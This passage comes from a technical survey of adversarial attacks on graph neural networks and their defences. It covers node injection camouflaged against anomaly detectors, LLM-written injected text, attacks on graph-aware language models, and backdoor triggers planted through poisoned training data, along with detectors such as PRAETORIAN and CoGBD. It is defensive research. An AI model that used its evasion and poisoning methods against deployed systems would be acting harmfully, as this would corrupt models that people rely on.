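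Jo and colleagues point out that several published feature attacks are easy to detect because they write values other than 0 and 1 into datasets like Cora, where each feature records only whether a word appears in a paper. An attack that uses only 0s and 1s is harder to detect because the defender has to judge whether a word fits the paper.

Zügner and colleagues built a test of this kind into Nettack. It links two words if they occur together in at least one paper, and asks how likely a random step from the paper's existing words is to reach the new one:

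$$p(i \mid S_v) = \frac{1}{|S_v|}\sum_{j\in S_v}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j}.$$

$S_v$ is the set of the paper's other words, $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ occur together somewhere, and $d_j$ is the number of words that occur with $j$. The new word passes if $p$ exceeds half the highest possible value. Suppose a paper has three words, which occur with 10, 20 and 50 others. The highest possible value is 0.057, so the threshold is 0.028. A new word that has occurred only with the first scores 0.033 and passes, while one that has occurred only with the other two scores 0.023 and fails.

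The test is weak when most pairs of words have occurred together at least once. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024) left the test out of their experiments in *Intruding with Words* because they found that it hardly restricted the attacker.

Jo and colleagues replace the rule with a learned feature scorer, LFO, which extends their HideNSeek measure from edges to features. LFO is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then rebuild it. It takes the possibly altered feature table and scores how likely each entry is to be original. It trains the same way as LEO, with nonzero entries as positive examples and randomly chosen zeros as negative ones.

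LFO was tested on Cora against Metattack and RWCS, an attack that alters the features of influential nodes. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing altered features from original ones.

| Attack | Scorer | 4% attack rate | 8% | 12% | 16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWCS | Word co-occurrence | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| RWCS | LFO | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Metattack | Word co-occurrence | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
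| Metattack | LFO | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

LFO is clearly better than the rule, but the comparison covers only one graph and two attacks, and neither attack was designed to evade LFO. The smallest RWCS attack was the hardest to detect. Since the autoencoder uses the features and not the edges, it would probably miss a paper whose words all fit together but belong to the wrong topic, which only the paper's links could show.

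### Why attackers add nodes

Attackers usually need access to another user's account or to the database to change that user's features or links, but they can open a new account without either, which is why groups of fraudsters use new accounts. Zheng, Zou and colleagues, in *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021), call modification attacks theoretically possible but difficult in practice, and treat node injection as more realistic.

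Zheng and colleagues also criticise KDD Cup 2020, the data-mining contest that made injection popular. Its defenders had the whole graph during training, including the nodes to be classified, so they could memorise the genuine nodes and treat every other node as injected. A bank can't do that, because honest customers open accounts every day. Zheng's team therefore has the model classify nodes that it never saw in training.

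Injection also gives the attacker more freedom. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* proves that, against an undefended linear GNN, the best injection attack does at least as much damage as the best modification attack with the same budget or a larger one. The proof replaces each false edge with a new node that connects the same two nodes and has features chosen to produce the same effect. The attacker can then adjust those features to do more harm. In the worked example, the attacker had to use existing nodes that scored 0.1, which lowered the average to 0.44. Two injected nodes that score 0 would lower it to 0.40.

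### What gives an injected node away

This freedom also exposes the attack. The same work shows that each step of adjusting an injected node's features either reduces their similarity to the target's features or leaves it unchanged. The node ends up less similar to its neighbours than almost any real node is, so its homophily falls far outside the normal range.

Before the model passes messages, a defender can cut every edge between nodes that are too dissimilar. GNNGuard, a widely used defence, works roughly this way. If the threshold is the lowest similarity found on any genuine edge, the filter removes no genuine edges. Under idealised assumptions about the features, injection then does no more harm than modification.

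Links can also reveal an injected node, though less reliably. A new node that connects several targets usually joins unrelated nodes, so few of its neighbours are linked to each other, but the same is true of many legitimate new nodes. The number of links is weak evidence because the attacker can choose it. Tao, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs*, allowed each injected node about as many links as the average real node had.

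General anomaly detectors look for all these signs at once. Tao and colleagues used five standard ones, none of which needs examples of attacks. One, the isolation forest, splits the data at random and flags nodes that end up alone after few splits. Another, an autoencoder, flags nodes it reconstructs poorly. The detectors received a summary of each node and its surroundings, so they could react to odd features as well as odd links.

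### Attacks that failed, and attacks that adapted

Early injection attacks did badly against both kinds of defence. In *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack*, the best similarity-based defence correctly classified 85.7% of the test papers in a version of Cora before any attack. Five injection attacks lowered this only to about 83%. Versions of the same attacks that rewarded similarity between the injected nodes and their neighbours lowered it to between 42% and 57%. A network that ignored the edges reached 62%, so it would have been a better choice against these attacks than the similarity-based defence.

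The gain was mostly limited to that kind of defence. Averaged over all the models tested on Cora, the similarity term lowered accuracy by a further two to six percentage points. Models that combined several defences, including training on attacked graphs, still reached 75% to 79% accuracy. The more careful attack did slightly less damage to models with no defence.

Injected nodes that pass a similarity filter can still fail other tests. Tao and colleagues attacked a network of 10,494 Amazon products with G-NIA, which in its original form made a GNN misclassify about 99% of its targets. The anomaly detectors caught 98% of the injected nodes, and still caught 91% when G-NIA included the similarity term. One likely reason is that cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the feature values. The feature rows (1, 2) and (10, 20) have a cosine similarity of 1, even if no real node has values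 near (10, 20).

Tao and colleagues then trained the attack against an opponent network whose task is to distinguish the surroundings of injected nodes from those of real ones. The table compares the three versions of G-NIA on the product network and on a network of Reddit posts. The distance is between a node's features and those of the most similar real node, and the error rates are for the target nodes after the detectors have removed what they flagged.

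| | Distance, products | Errors, products | Distance, Reddit | Errors, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.73 | 25–26% | 0.85 | 9% |
| G-NIA | 23.4 | 21–25% | 17.1 | 8% |
| With similarity term | 9.6 | 24–32% | 8.8 | 8–9% |
| With camouflage | 1.5 | 55–57% | 1.1 | 45–51% |

Filtering brought the errors back to about their normal level when the attack wasn't camouflaged. The camouflaged attack still succeeded on roughly half the targets, down from 99% on the product network with no detector present. Hiding therefore makes the attack much less effective. On a much larger citation network, the camouflaged version of G-NIA had little effect, producing error rates of 33% to 35%, compared with 30% without an attack.

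The experiment has two limitations. First, about one node in six was injected, so the detectors would raise far more false alarms for each correct one in a real network with only a handful of injected nodes. Second, the five detectors had not been trained on camouflaged nodes. A detector that had been might still find them, because on the product network they were twice as far from their nearest real node as real nodes were from theirs.

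An attacker can avoid the problem of invented features by using real profiles. In the experiment with real users in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, stronger attacks even raised the measured homophily for most of the models, because the added links connected users who were already similar.

### Does the altered vector correspond to any text?

In many graphs, each node's features are a row of numbers that a text encoder computes from a text, such as an abstract or a user's biography. Most attacks choose those numbers directly, but an attacker on a real platform can only submit text. The defender picks the encoder and may keep it private. If the encoder counts words, nearly all entries should be zero, so an injected row full of decimals would be obvious.

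Lei and colleagues tested whether injection still works when the attacker has to supply text instead of numbers. Their first method computed a harmful row of numbers and used a second model to turn it into text. The text did not reproduce the row, and on Cora its numbers had an average cosine similarity of only 0.14 to the intended ones. Adding a term that pulled the injected rows towards those of real papers raised this to 0.67, but the text remained incoherent. The second method asked a language model to write misleading papers, for example ones that mix several topics. The third chose which words a paper should contain and had a language model write a text that used them.

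The table shows the accuracy of a GCN on Cora when the defender uses GTR, an encoder based on a language model. The ranges cover different ways of placing the links.

| What the attacker injected | Accuracy | Readable text? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | |
| Rows of numbers, strongest attack | 31% | None exists |
| Rows turned back into text | 66–77% | No |
| Papers written from a prompt | 81–86% | Yes |
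| Papers written around chosen words | 78% | Mostly |

Attacks lose most of their effect when the attacker has to write text. The third method was much more effective when the defender's encoder only recorded which words occur, lowering accuracy from 86% to 48%. The attacker had chosen the words for this encoder, so changing the encoder is an easy defence.

Similarity filters are less help here than they might seem. If a target paper has $k$ recorded words and the injected one has $m$, a filter that requires a cosine similarity of at least $c$ leaves room for

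$$\lfloor m - c\sqrt{mk}\,\rfloor$$

words from other topics. With 20 words each and a threshold of 0.2, the injected paper needs to share only 4 words with its target, and the other 16 can be harmful. The attacker does have to write a text that contains them all. To lower accuracy by 10% against a similarity filter, the injected papers needed about as many recorded words as the wordiest real ones, or more. When Lei and colleagues demanded more words, the language models left more of them out.

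That last obstacle is probably smaller now. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 3 8B, and current models are much better at writing fluent text to specification. Defenders should therefore not rely on clumsy writing to reveal an injected node.

A more durable option is to have a language model classify the papers from their text. On Pubmed, such a model was 89.8% accurate with or without the neighbours' texts, and 89.3% accurate under attack. Using only a paper's own text limits the damage that injected neighbours can do, but on graphs like Cora it can lower accuracy more than the attack does. On Cora, ignoring the neighbours lowered accuracy from 79% to 68%, while the attack lowered it only to 75%.

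### When text and links disagree

Ignoring a node's neighbours does not help if the attacker has changed the node's own text. *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Lei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on edges with attacks on text, using ten graphs from four domains. The study tested ordinary GNNs, GNNs with built-in defences, and language models adapted to read graphs. The attacks at prediction time changed 20% of the edges or replaced the texts of 40% of the test nodes.

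Models that withstood false edges generally did badly against replaced texts, and vice versa. GNNGuard, an old and simple defence, was among the best against false edges when it used a modern text encoder. Earlier comparisons had underrated it because they used crude word counts. Against replaced texts it was among the weaker models, while a plain GCN held up well. As described at the start of the section, a model that relies on a node's features more than its links is vulnerable when the features are false.

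Language models fine-tuned on the texts of a node and its neighbours also resisted false edges at prediction time but not replaced texts, and they lost a lot of accuracy when the attacker corrupted the training data. With 80% of the training texts replaced on Citeseer, the accuracy of one such model fell by 25%, compared with 5% to 10% for most GNNs.

Detection is difficult because both attacks produce the same symptom. If a paper about genetics has five neighbours about logic, either its text or its links may be false. The defender has to decide which, because the two need different remedies.

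Lei and colleagues' SFT-auto checks whether a node's text or links have been attacked. They fine-tune a language model on ordinary nodes and on nodes whose text they have replaced with text from another class, adding "text attacked" to the possible answers. If the model gives that answer, it classifies the node again from its neighbours alone. Otherwise, the method checks the links and flags the node if its similarity to more than half of its neighbours is below 0.5. For flagged nodes, it keeps the text and drops the dissimilar neighbours. SFT-auto was more evenly robust than any of the other models. A version that used a GCN instead of the language model was far worse at detecting replaced text, so reading the text seems to be essential. The fixed similarity threshold remains a weakness in heterophilous graphs.

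The way a graph is presented to a language model also affects how vulnerable the model is to attack. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025) attacked two models that translate the graph into a form a language model can process. One of them, LLaGA, describes each node by a fixed-length list of its neighbours. When Metattack changed 10% of Cora's edges at prediction time, LLaGA's accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.44. If a node has too few neighbours to fill its list, LLaGA adds placeholders, and replacing these with unrelated nodes lowered accuracy to between 0.30 and 0.42. A defender could watch for nodes whose lists suddenly fill up. Olatunji and colleagues instead propose using a language model to correct altered features, combined with filters from GNN research that remove false links.

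### What detectors face in 2026

Recent injection attacks need only small changes to the graph and little knowledge of the model. In *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026), the attacker adds one node with one link per target and knows nothing about the model except the scores it returns. The attack misled ordinary GNNs on up to about 94% of the targets on Pubmed. A single link is too small a change for any test on the whole graph to detect, and a new node with one link is not unusual, so the only remaining clue in the graph is the mismatch between the new node and its only neighbour. The attack also has to query the model repeatedly as it learns, and an operator who logs queries could notice that.

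*PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) describes an attack that needs only one query and no training. It also works on models that predict a property of a whole graph, such as a molecule. By default, though, its injected nodes have no features, and their links carry specially chosen weights. A system that checks its input could reject both, and Kohli and Sikdar say that suitable filtering would prevent the worst effects. Such a check would not stop an attacker who gives the new node plausible features and an ordinary link.

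## Backdoor triggers in training data

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a model learns from poisoned training data. It makes the model predict the attacker's chosen class whenever a certain pattern, called the trigger, is present. Suppose a fraudster can tamper with the data a bank uses to train its model. The fraudster attaches an odd cluster of three small accounts to each of ten customers and makes sure all ten are labeled "honest". The model learns to associate such clusters with honesty, so when the fraudster attaches one to a criminal account months later, the model classifies that account as honest.

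Formally, the attacker attaches triggers to a small set $V_B$ of training nodes, the victims, and gives them all the target label $y_t$. Training on the altered graph $G'$ then minimises

$$\sum_{v\in V_C}\ell\big(f_\theta(G')_v,\,y_v\big)+\sum_{v\in V_B}\ell\big(f_\theta(G')_v,\,y_t\big),$$

where $V_C$ contains the labelled nodes that the attacker left alone. The first sum keeps the model accurate on ordinary nodes, and the second teaches it the trigger.

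An ordinary poisoning attack such as Metattack lowers accuracy across the graph, so an owner who tests the model on trusted data will notice it. A backdoored model usually passes that test because the test data do not contain the trigger. Researchers therefore report both attack success rate and clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of test nodes from other classes that the model assigns to $y_t$ once they carry the trigger. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on nodes without the trigger. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 85% for four attacks on four graphs. Clean accuracy averaged 67.9%, compared with 69.5% for models trained on clean graphs. The largest drop was from 83.6% to 75.9%, and an owner would notice even that only if they knew what accuracy to expect.

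### Kinds of trigger

Most triggers are subgraphs. The attacker adds a few new nodes, typically three, and links at least one of them to the target node. A feature trigger instead changes some of the target node's own features and leaves all links unchanged, so defences that look for suspicious links or extra nodes can't detect it. SPEAR, a feature-trigger attack from 2025, changes about 2% of a node's features, or ten of the 500 in the Pubmed dataset.

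Backdoors also differ depending on whether the model classifies whole graphs or individual nodes. If it classifies whole graphs, such as molecules, the attacker inserts the trigger into some of the training graphs and changes their labels. To find the poisoned graphs, the defender can compare each training graph with graphs known to be clean. If the model classifies nodes, the attacked nodes and their triggers are all part of one large graph, and the defender may have no clean part to compare them with.

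### Pruning, outlier detection and the attacks that evaded them

Early backdoor attacks on nodes were not designed to avoid detection. SBA attaches a random subgraph with random features. GTA trains a generator to design a trigger for each victim, but optimizes the generator only for attack success. The resulting trigger nodes rarely resemble the victim, so a defender can prune every link between nodes with dissimilar features, as when searching for adversarial edges.

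UGBA (2023) added a penalty for triggers that differ from their victim nodes. Its trigger nodes resemble their victims but can still be unusual for the graph as a whole, so outlier detection can find them by removing nodes that an autoencoder reconstructs poorly. DPGBA (2024) then trained its generator against a network that tries to tell trigger nodes from real ones, which keeps the triggers within the normal range of the data.

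Yang and colleagues' results on OGB-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, follow this sequence closely. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | No defence | Pruning | Outlier detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| UGBA | 99% | 99% | 2% |
| DPGBA | 92% | 91% | 94% |

On Cora, however, GTA still succeeded on 58% of nodes after pruning and on 98% after outlier detection. Yang and colleagues applied both defences only in training. Applying them to the test graph as well might have removed the triggers directly and improved the results. On OGB-arxiv, the successful defences against GTA reduced clean accuracy from 63% to 39%.

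DPGBA's triggers also have a weakness, because a trigger node's features can be normal for the graph but unlike those of the node it is attached to. When Pan and Chen (2026) repeated the test in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, pruning reduced DPGBA's success to 0.2% on OGB-arxiv and 21% on Cora, but success was still 92% on Flickr, a network of images.

### When a small subgraph decides the prediction

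Research on whole-graph backdoors instead focused on a trigger's effect on the prediction. A trigger has to override the other evidence in the graph, so a small part of a poisoned graph should determine the answer. Tools such as GNNExplainer search for the part of a graph that matters most to a prediction. They give each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights until a small subgraph $S$ is enough to reproduce the model's answer.

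Jiang and Li (2022), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability*, proposed measuring how decisive $S$ is with two quantities. If $f(G)_y$ is the probability that the model gives to its original answer $y$, then

$$\text{fidelity} = f(G)_y - f(G\setminus S)_y, \qquad \text{infidelity} = f(G)_y - f(S)_y.$$

Fidelity is the loss of confidence when $S$ is removed, and infidelity is the loss when only $S$ remains. Suppose a model gives a poisoned molecule a probability of 0.98 for the target class. The probability falls to 0.15 without the trigger and is 0.95 for the trigger alone, so fidelity is 0.83 and infidelity is 0.03. For a clean molecule, the three probabilities might be 0.90, 0.60 and 0.70, which makes fidelity 0.30 and infidelity 0.20. Subtracting infidelity from fidelity gives an explainability score of 0.80 for the poisoned molecule and 0.10 for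 the clean one.

Jiang and Li flag a graph if its score exceeds the highest score in a small set of clean graphs. They then delete the flagged graph's most important edges and classify it again. The number of edges to delete depends on how unevenly importance is spread, because a trigger with ten edges concentrates importance far more than one with eighty. The threshold is fragile because the class of some clean molecules depends on one small chemical group, and a single such molecule in the clean set could raise the threshold above the scores of most poisoned graphs.

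Downer, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training*, found that explanations don't isolate triggers reliably. GNNExplainer kept all six trigger edges in one molecule but missed most of the trigger edges in a graph from another dataset. So they combined seven measures, including the explainability score, the model's confidence when given only the explanatory subgraph $S$, how closely connected the nodes of $S$ are, how much the nodes' degrees vary, and how quickly the explainer converges. A measure counts as a vote for "poisoned" if it lies beyond the upper or lower quartile of its values on clean graphs.

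The table compares this method, which here needs two votes to raise an alarm, to the explainability score alone and to XGBD, another explanation-based detector. The numbers are F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of poisoned graphs found and have a maximum of 1.

| Trigger | Seven measures | Explainability score | XGBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Random subgraph, labels unchanged | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
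| Common small pattern | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Changes optimised for each graph | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Random subgraph at unimportant nodes | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Edges chosen to evade the explainer | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.39 |

For the last row, Downer and colleagues trained a generator to add edges that GNNExplainer would rate as unimportant. The combined method's detection performance fell only slightly, probably because it is hard to make an edge that affects the prediction rate as unimportant.

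The combined method consistently beats its predecessors, but it would raise many false alarms. Its thresholds are set at the quartiles, so a quarter of clean graphs exceed each one. If the seven measures were independent, 55% of clean graphs would receive at least two votes. Two of the published averages also cannot come from the same set of runs. For triggers with unchanged labels, the average accuracy of 57% at two votes caps the average F1 score at 0.72, but the reported average is 0.78.

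### Dropping edges at random

RIGBD (2025) applies similar reasoning to single nodes without an explainer. It runs the trained model many times, drops random edges each time, and looks for nodes whose predictions vary unusually widely. Losing some edges changes a clean node's prediction little because the node typically has several neighbours that support its class, but a victim's prediction may depend on a single edge to the trigger.

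Suppose a victim's probability for the target class is 0.95 with the trigger and 0.10 without it, and each run drops half of the edges. If one edge connects the trigger, the variance over the runs is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot(0.95-0.10)^2 = 0.18.$$

A clean node whose probability stays between 0.85 and 0.95 has a variance of at most 0.0025. But the attacker can lower the victim's variance by connecting it to the trigger with several edges, any one of which is enough. With three edges, the victim loses contact with the trigger in only one run out of eight, and the variance falls to 0.08. With ten edges, it would be 0.0007, less than that of many clean nodes.

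Studies disagree on how well RIGBD works. Pan and Chen found that it reduced the success rates of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA to at most 13% on all four graphs. In Yang and colleagues' tests, which also included SBA, the average success rate was still 55%. They attribute the gap to attack strength, because reducing the number of UGBA's victims from 40 to 10 and loosening its similarity setting raised its success rate under RIGBD from 0.4% to 92%. Attack strength can't be the whole explanation, since both teams used 565 victims on OGB-arxiv, yet GTA's success rate after RIGBD was 95% in Yang and colleagues' tests and zero in Pan and Chen's. The attacks' other settings or the way each team tuned the defence may also matter.

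Only Pan and Chen tested feature triggers, so there is no such dispute about these triggers. They found that SPEAR, which uses feature triggers, still succeeded on 62% to nearly 100% of nodes under the RIGBD defense. When they dropped edges around the nodes SPEAR had attacked, the predictions for those nodes varied no more than the predictions for clean nodes.

### PRAETORIAN

Yang and colleagues designed their defence, PRAETORIAN, around the influence that any effective trigger needs. An attacker can get this influence from a few very powerful nodes or from the combined effect of several nodes, and PRAETORIAN has a score for each case.

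The external-influence score $S_{\text{ext}}$ measures the power of a single node. PRAETORIAN hides the features of node $i$, runs the model again, and compares each neighbour's new prediction $\bar p_j$ with the old one $p_j$:

$$S_{\text{ext}}(i)=\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\Big(D_{KL}(p_j\,\|\,\bar p_j)+\mathrm{JSD}(p_j,\bar p_j)\Big).$$

In a two-class problem, if hiding a trigger node lowers its victim's probability for the target class from 0.95 to 0.20, the KL term is 1.34. If hiding an ordinary neighbour lowers that probability only to 0.90, the term is 0.02.

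The internal-correlation score $S_{\text{int}}$ is meant for triggers whose nodes work together. An autoencoder learns to predict a node's hidden features from the surrounding graph. Trigger nodes tend to follow a repeated pattern, so the rest of the trigger gives the missing node away. With $x_i'$ for the predicted features, the score is

$$S_{\text{int}}(i)=\frac{1}{\big(1-\cos(x_i,x_i')\big)^3}.$$

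A cosine similarity of 0.5 gives a score of 8, and a similarity of 0.9 gives 1,000. Outlier detection removes nodes that are too hard to reconstruct, whereas PRAETORIAN flags nodes that are too easy to predict. A DPGBA trigger can therefore pass outlier detection and still be flagged by PRAETORIAN.

A theorem supports the use of two scores. Yang and colleagues split a trigger's total effect on the victim into the sum of its nodes' separate effects and a remainder that arises only from their combination. If the total has size $\Theta$, at least one of the two parts must have size $\Theta/2$ or more. The theorem applies to the exact quantities, which the scores only approximate. Over 40 runs, the rank correlation with the exact quantities was 0.66 for the external score and 0.61 for the internal one.

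PRAETORIAN combines the scores, passes them along the edges so that triggers raise the scores of their victims, and ranks the labelled nodes. It finds the largest gap between consecutive scores in the top 10% and keeps the nodes above it. If at least five of these nodes share a label, PRAETORIAN treats that label as the suspected target and searches the nodes' surroundings for triggers, and otherwise it raises no alarm.

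PRAETORIAN reduced the average success rate of SBA, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA from 85% to 0.55% on Cora, Pubmed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv. GNNGuard, the best earlier defence in the comparison, reduced it to 35%. With PRAETORIAN, clean accuracy averaged 68.8%, slightly above that of the undefended models. On average, 98.5% of the nodes it flagged as victims were victims, and it found 94.6% of all victims and 91.2% of all trigger nodes. PRAETORIAN needed both its internal and external scores. With only the internal score, GTA succeeded on 96% of nodes on OGB-arxiv, and with only the external score, DPGBA succeeded on 93%.

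False alarms were rare. In five runs on each clean graph, PRAETORIAN flagged no nodes on Cora or Flickr, an average of 2.2 on Pubmed and 3.2 on OGB-arxiv. The rule requiring five nodes with the same label helps prevent false alarms, but it would also miss any attack with fewer than five victims. Yang and colleagues argue that a model can't learn a trigger from so few examples, but their smallest attacks had ten victims, so the experiments don't settle this. When they raised the requirement to eleven nodes, the average success rate on Cora was 46%.

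### Attacks designed against PRAETORIAN

Yang and colleagues also tested five attacks designed to evade their defence, PRAETORIAN, and three had little success. In one, an attacker with a full copy of PRAETORIAN optimised DPGBA's triggers against it. Two of the three nodes in each trigger escaped the initial detection, but PRAETORIAN detected the trigger through the third, and the success rate fell from 98% to zero. Triggers that were weak in training and strong at test time also had a success rate of zero, and attacks with several target labels succeeded no more than 2.2% of the time.

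The fourth attack was harder to detect. It used a single trigger node, which leaves no internal pattern, and it was a clean-label attack, meaning that its victims already belonged to the target class and needed no false labels. Clean labels also weaken the external score, because hiding the trigger hardly changes the prediction for a node whose real class is the target. In the hardest case, a version of DPGBA with ten victims, PRAETORIAN found only 28% of the victims and reduced the attack's success rate from 54% to 18%. Adding victims made the attack easier to find, and with 80 victims the success rate after the defence was zero.

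The fifth attack got past the defence, but only on a large scale. It added noise with 30 times the normal spread to the trigger nodes' features, to destroy the pattern inside the trigger. With enough victims or large enough triggers, more than 80% of attacks on Cora still succeeded, in some cases with little loss of clean accuracy. The largest setting Yang and colleagues tried combined 160 victims with triggers of 100 nodes each. That would add 16,000 nodes to a graph of 2,708, which the owner would notice by counting nodes. The researchers suggest checking for unusual degrees. An ordinary outlier detector should also easily find features with 30 times the normal spread.

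### Covering feature triggers too

Pan and Chen's defence, CoGBD, aims to detect both subgraph and feature triggers with one signal, which is essentially the node homophily that can also expose injected nodes. Homophily should fall whether the attacker gives the victim node dissimilar neighbours or changes its features. The table shows the averages on OGB-arxiv.

| | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
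| Clean nodes | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Victims | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Trigger nodes | −0.10 | 0.80 | 0.09 | None |

The low value for DPGBA's trigger nodes is consistent with pruning having removed them on this graph. UGBA's trigger nodes are almost indistinguishable from clean nodes. SPEAR's victim nodes stand out on this graph, but on Flickr they averaged 0.31, compared with 0.32 for clean nodes.

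Pan and Chen also offer a proof that every effective backdoor lowers the average homophily of its victims, but its assumptions are close to its conclusion. They assume that feature triggers move a victim away from its neighbours when they move it towards the target class, and they directly assume that the new links in subgraph triggers reduce the similarity between the victim and its neighbourhood. These assumptions are plausible when the victim comes from another class. In a clean-label attack on a homophilous graph, the victim and most of its neighbours already belong to the target class, so there is much less reason to expect a drop in homophily.

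Since the averages can be so close, CoGBD does not use homophily directly. It trains an autoencoder to rebuild each node's features $x_i$ and the combined features $m_i$ of its neighbours. With $\hat x_i$ and $\hat m_i$ for the rebuilt versions, the suspicion score is

$$e_i=\lVert x_i-\hat x_i\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert m_i-\hat m_i\rVert^2+\beta\lVert x_i-\hat m_i\rVert^2.$$

The last term is large when a node does not match its neighbourhood. All three terms are necessary. Without the last one, the UGBA attack succeeded on 54% of nodes on OGB-arxiv and the DPGBA attack on 79%, compared with 3% and 0.1% against the full method.

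CoGBD treats the 3% of nodes with the highest scores as suspicious. Across the four graphs, this reduced the success rates of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA to at most 2.9%. SPEAR's success rate was zero on three graphs and 7.3% on Pubmed. Clean accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of an undefended model's, except in a few cases where it rose by more.

CoGBD is a good defence but a poor way to tell whether an attack has taken place, because it flags 3% of the nodes even when nobody has attacked the graph. The training part of OGB-arxiv has about 135,000 nodes, so 3% is roughly 4,060. If SPEAR has poisoned 565 of them, at most 14% of the flags can be right. The defence does little harm to the model, since training with CoGBD on clean graphs lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 points. Pan and Chen did not test CoGBD against an attacker who knows the method and could try to choose trigger features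 that match each victim's neighbourhood.

### Removing the backdoor

Finding most of the poisoned nodes is not enough to make a model safe. When Yang and colleagues deleted everything PRAETORIAN had flagged and retrained the model, attacks still succeeded on 66% of nodes. One reason is that the model can relearn the trigger from a few missed victims. On OGB-arxiv, PRAETORIAN missed about 9% of UGBA's 565 victims, leaving about 50 poisoned examples. On Cora, ten are enough for a strong attack. Pan and Chen also point out that DPGBA's triggers imitate the surroundings of nodes in the target class, so even a model trained on cleaned data may respond to them.

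Both defences therefore use the flagged nodes as counterexamples, a step known as unlearning. PRAETORIAN trains on the cleaned graph while also penalising the model for giving the target label to flagged nodes:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{v\in V_F}\ell\big(f(G_F)_v,\,y_v\big)-\sum_{v\in V_S}\ell\big(f(G')_v,\,y_t\big).$$

$G_F$ is the graph without the flagged nodes, $V_F$ is the set of labelled nodes in $G_F$, and $V_S$ is the set of flagged victims and triggers. The second sum uses the poisoned graph $G'$, so the model trains on the triggers and learns not to follow them. The table shows the average success rates after each kind of repair, all with the same flagged nodes.

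| Graph | Deletion only | Plus unlearning on victims | Plus unlearning on triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 62.4% | 4.7% | 0.8% |
| Pubmed | 70.4% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| OGB-arxiv | 65.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Unlearning also explains how PRAETORIAN can stop an attack despite missing many of the poisoned nodes. On Pubmed, it found only three quarters of the nodes that GTA poisoned, but the attack's success rate fell from 94% to 0.3%.

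CoGBD flags many clean nodes, and each wrongly flagged node makes the model unlearn a correct label. To limit this, CoGBD weights its counterexamples by how suspicious they are. Without these weights, clean accuracy on OGB-arxiv was two to five points lower.

### Clean-label and cross-paradigm attacks

Clean-label attacks, including one published in 2025, do not change any training labels, so defenders cannot detect them by checking the labels. Yang and colleagues could not find public code for the published attacks on node classification. They adapted UGBA and DPGBA to make their one-node attacks, and an attack designed for clean labels from the start might do better.

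Cross-paradigm attacks work even when the attacker doesn't know how the victim will train the model. The victim might train a GNN on labels, train it by comparing altered versions of the same graph (contrastive learning), or adapt a pre-trained model with a small learned addition to its input (prompt learning). Older triggers transfer badly between these methods. DPGBA, an older attack, succeeded on 93% of Pubmed nodes against an ordinary GNN but on only 20% against a prompt-based one (Liu and Li, 2025, *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*).

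The CP-GBA attack starts from real subgraphs around nodes of the target class. It groups them by similarity, keeps a small set of representative ones, and optimises these through prompt learning. It then gives each victim node the trigger that resembles it most. Averaged across model types, CP-GBA succeeded on 92% to 96% of nodes without a defence and on 88% to 91% under the RIGBD defence.

The table shows which detectors researchers have tested against the newer attacks, with the range of success rates that remained.

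| Attack | Pruning | Outlier detection | RIGBD | PRAETORIAN | CoGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEAR (feature trigger) | 95–100% | 73–99% | 62–100% | Not tested | 0–7% |
| CP-GBA (cross-paradigm) | 91–97% | 91–96% | 88–91% | Not tested | Not tested |
| One-node clean-label variants | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 0–18% | Not tested |

PRAETORIAN would probably struggle to detect SPEAR. SPEAR's feature trigger has no separate nodes whose pattern could reveal it, and it acts mainly on the node that carries it, whereas PRAETORIAN's external score measures a node's effect on its neighbours. CP-GBA may be easier for PRAETORIAN to detect, because it draws its triggers from a small pool (20 were enough on Cora) and the internal score is designed to find repeated patterns. CoGBD's performance against CP-GBA is harder to predict. CP-GBA rewards similarity along the trigger's links, as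 UGBA does, and CoGBD worked well against UGBA.

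## Checking a deployed model for tampering and theft

An owner can lose control of a graph neural network even if nobody changes the graph. Suppose the bank trains a fraud model on clean data and pays a cloud service to run it. Someone with access to the service's storage could change the model's weights, or a competitor could send the model many queries and train a copy on the answers. The bank might also have trained the model on another company's data without permission. Each of these problems needs its own audit.

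| Question | Who asks it | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Are the weights still the ones the owner trained? | The model's owner, or an auditor the owner authorises | Queries to the deployed model, or the stored weights themselves |
| Is another model a copy of this one? | The model's owner | Queries to the suspect model, and for some methods its node representations |
| Did a model train on this data? | The data's owner | Confidence scores from the suspect model, and a chance to mark the data before it leaks |

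### Checking the weights through queries

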